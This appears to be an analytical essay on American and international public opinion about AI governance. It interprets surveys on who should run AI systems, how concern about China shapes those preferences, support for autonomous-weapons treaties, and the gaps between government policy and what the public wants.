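Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

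Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion. For some people it may have been a firm opinion, because someone who thinks nobody should run such powerful systems had no better answer. Balara reported that voters in the December 2025 Fox News poll disagreed about who should regulate AI.

The question was also about who should run AI systems, which is different from who should make the rules. Airlines, for example, operate planes under international safety standards. Someone who wanted the same arrangement for AI, with private firms running the systems and international inspectors checking them, would have to answer "private firms" and would look like an opponent of international governance.

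A public-private partnership could also be entirely domestic, such as one between the Pentagon and a company in California. The combined figure for the two partnerships therefore shows support for sharing control, but not necessarily with other countries.

### How worry about China affects the answer

Sargent and colleagues used a regression to see which attitudes were associated with which answers, controlling for age, income, sex and the importance people gave to oversight and American leadership. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of choosing an option over "none of the above" for each extra point of concern about China leading in AI, on a scale from 0 to 10.

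| Option | Change in log-odds per point | Odds multiplied by, over ten points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | +0.135 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Private firms | +0.108 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Public-private partnership | +0.044 | 1.6 | No |
| Multinational partnership | −0.046 | 0.6 | No |

The third column is *e* raised to the power of ten times the number in the second column. For the US government, that is *e*^1.35, or about 3.9. If, for example, 10% of people with no concern about China chose the US government and 40% chose "none of the above", the odds would be 1 to 4. Among otherwise similar people with the highest level of concern, the odds would be about 3.9 to 4, so the two answers would be almost equally common.

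This difference is large because it compares opposite ends of the scale. Each extra point of concern is associated with only 14% higher odds.

Worry about China therefore seems to draw people towards American institutions, but there is no clear sign that it turns them against multinational ones. Sargent and colleagues go further, saying that the United States may need to reduce its wider tensions with China before Americans will accept governance by non-American institutions. But they asked people whom they trusted most, and someone who put the US government first might still accept an international body as a second choice.

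Preference for the US government looks stronger when the two competitive attitudes are combined. The coefficients imply that someone who rates both their concern about China and the importance of American leadership three points higher than an otherwise similar person has about twice the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues don't report a test of this comparison, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

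Wanting strong oversight has the opposite effect to concern about China, so someone who cares a lot about both is pulled in two directions. Each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring AI went with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership and 12% higher odds of choosing the US government.

Generation X and older generations were more likely than Generation Z to choose a multinational partnership, although Pew found that older Americans care more than younger ones about their country leading in AI. Many older people presumably think their country can share control of AI with others and still stay ahead.

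### Support for treaties depends on the treaty

Most Americans support a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 74% of 1,202 adults surveyed in July and August 2025 wanted the United States to work towards one. A UN agency would monitor and enforce the ban, according to the Program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Support was almost the same among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

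The programme gives people a briefing and the best arguments on each side before asking for a decision, and experts from both sides review the material. One of the opposing arguments was that enemies could gain an advantage if America and its allies limited themselves. Between 60% and 64% of people found each opposing argument convincing, compared with between 74% and 81% for each supporting argument. At least a third must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing, and most people still wanted the treaty.

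This is better evidence than an ordinary poll, because supporters had considered the risk that rivals wouldn't hold back. But everyone read the arguments before answering, so the result doesn't show how much the arguments changed people's minds. The participants also came from opt-in panels.

Support for the treaty fell from 81% in March 2024 to 74% about 17 months later. Over the same period, support for making some AI programs pass a government test before release fell only from 81% to 79%. Americans may be losing some enthusiasm for international limits while keeping it for domestic ones, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

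Cooperation on general safety standards is less popular. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 55% of likely voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, while 71% supported compulsory safety testing before release. Among Republicans, 49% supported coordinating with allies, far fewer than supported export controls.

This is surprising, since allies are the easiest countries to cooperate with. Perhaps people associate the word "coordinate" with meetings and a ban on killer robots with protection. People can also see why a weapons ban has to be international, but may wonder why American safety tests should wait for agreement with France.

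These polls are consistent with Gallup's finding that most Americans support building autonomous weapons if other countries do, because someone might want the weapons only while there is no treaty.

### Does rivalry lower support for international rules?

Three findings suggest that rivalry makes people less willing to share control of AI. Of the seven publics, those of the two main rivals, the United States and China, are the least enthusiastic about international rules. Americans who worry about China are more likely to choose their own government to govern AI. Li also found that people in both countries trust the rival's government least.

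All three are correlations, and each has another plausible explanation. China and the United States differ from the other countries in more ways than their rivalry. Americans who worry about China might also be more patriotic and so choose the US government even if China had no AI industry. Distrust of a rival government may have nothing to do with AI.

Experiments can rule out such explanations, but the two most relevant ones found no clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist message barely changed support for cooperating with China, and DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that news of foreign autonomous weapons didn't change support for global limits. Both experiments could have missed a small effect.

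Rivalry probably makes people somewhat keener on national control, but nobody has shown that it makes them reject international rules. A good test would use Lundgren and Tallberg's choices, name the members of each agreement, and randomly assign some people to read about competition with a rival first. If reading about China lowered support for rules that included China but not for rules among allies, the reason would likely be distrust of China. If it lowered support for both, people would probably be reacting against international control in general.

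### Would support survive the costs?

A real treaty would have drawbacks. Foreign inspectors might enter American or Chinese data centres, companies might have to delay their best models, and a country might give up a lead in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention these drawbacks in their proposals, so their results measure how attractive international rules sound before anyone has argued against them.

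Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, tested three kinds of argument in the same six countries as the study of global agreements: about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and ways to regulate it without government. All three could change support for regulation, but arguments about costs lowered it the most in most policy areas. The experiment was about regulation by governments, and opponents of a treaty could also object to the loss of sovereignty.

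The most persuasive argument against slowing AI development is probably the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

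A treaty is meant to remove this dilemma by slowing everyone at once, but it does so only if the rival complies. Whether a treaty seems worthwhile therefore depends on how likely cheating is and how much damage it would do. Suppose someone values a treaty that both countries keep at +10, no treaty at 0, and a treaty that the rival secretly breaks at −20. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, the treaty is worth having when

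10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above two-thirds. If inspectors could catch cheating early and limit the damage to −5, a one-in-three chance of compliance would be enough.

A person who gives China a 50% chance of complying should therefore oppose the first treaty and support the second, even though their trust in China is the same in both cases. This may be why people in the 2024 experiment liked agreements with enforcement. When pollsters ask only whether people support "an international agreement", they leave out enforcement, which would matter most to such a person.

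Research on climate policy gives some evidence that people are sincere when they say they support global rules. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries and found strong majority support for a global carbon price that would fund equal cash payments to everyone. About three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported it, although it would cost their countries money. A list experiment found no sign that they were exaggerating their support to look good.

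Support for an international AI treaty could be more fragile than support for a climate treaty. A country that secretly trained a much more powerful AI system might gain a military advantage, and outsiders might not find out until it used the system. Secretly burning more coal brings a modest economic advantage, and satellites can often detect the pollution. Even sincere support for an AI treaty could therefore disappear quickly after one credible report of cheating.

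The Maryland poll shows that people can still support a weapons treaty after hearing an argument that enemies could gain an advantage. No pollster seems to have described a treaty on advanced AI, with named members and a specified delay, and then told people that inspectors would catch only some violations. Researchers could randomly vary the stated chance of detection, for example from 50% to 95%, to find the point at which most people in each country would support signing.

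### How far do governments depart from public opinion?

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the major powers' approaches are out of line with what people want. The most popular combination in their experiment was safety rules that governments make internationally. They think the EU comes closest to this combination and the American approach, which emphasises innovation, technology firms and national rules, is furthest from it.

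This is a fair description of American opinion, but whether the rules are international or national makes almost no difference. The published estimates imply that Americans would choose the most popular combination 60% of the time and the one that resembles their government's approach 40% of the time. Of that 20-point gap, choosing safety over innovation accounts for 16.8 points, government over firms for 2.8, and international over national rules for 0.4. Strict national safety rules set by the American government would therefore close nearly all of the gap.

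Other polls find the same gap on safety. In September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments.

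The preference for government over firms is small, even though 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most Americans also distrust their government to regulate AI, and people who distrust both have no strong reason to prefer either. Some of them may have answered "none of the above" in RAND's survey.

The Chinese government's approach is closer to what its own public says it wants. Chinese respondents preferred government control and national rules, and had no clear preference for safety over innovation. If anything, China's leaders sound more supportive of international rules than their public when they call for global governance of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg say China's model departs from people's preferences on international rules and partly on safety, but they are comparing it with the average of all seven countries.

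European governments may be moving away from what their citizens want on AI regulation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, surveyed people in several countries in April 2025, when governments were considering easing their AI rules, citing innovation. It concluded that people did not want weaker regulation.

On international governance, the clearest gap between American public opinion and US policy concerns autonomous weapons. Three-quarters of Americans want their government to work for a ban, but the government opposes one and has been developing such weapons since 2023. More than a hundred countries support a ban, according to the Program for Public Consultation, but Russia, Britain, India, South Korea and Israel don't.

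The people in the Maryland poll had read the main arguments against a ban, so ignorance can't fully explain why they disagree with their government. Governments may still have reasons that the public hasn't considered. Officials know more than voters do about how hard it would be to check whether a drone can fire on its own, since a software change might be enough to let it do so.

Politicians can also ignore the disagreement with little political risk, because few people base their vote on AI. A treaty would need more active support than a domestic rule, since two-thirds of the US Senate must approve it and neither party usually holds that many seats. Enough voters in both parties would back a ban on autonomous weapons. Supporters of broader cooperation on AI standards, even with allies, would first have to win over more Republicans.
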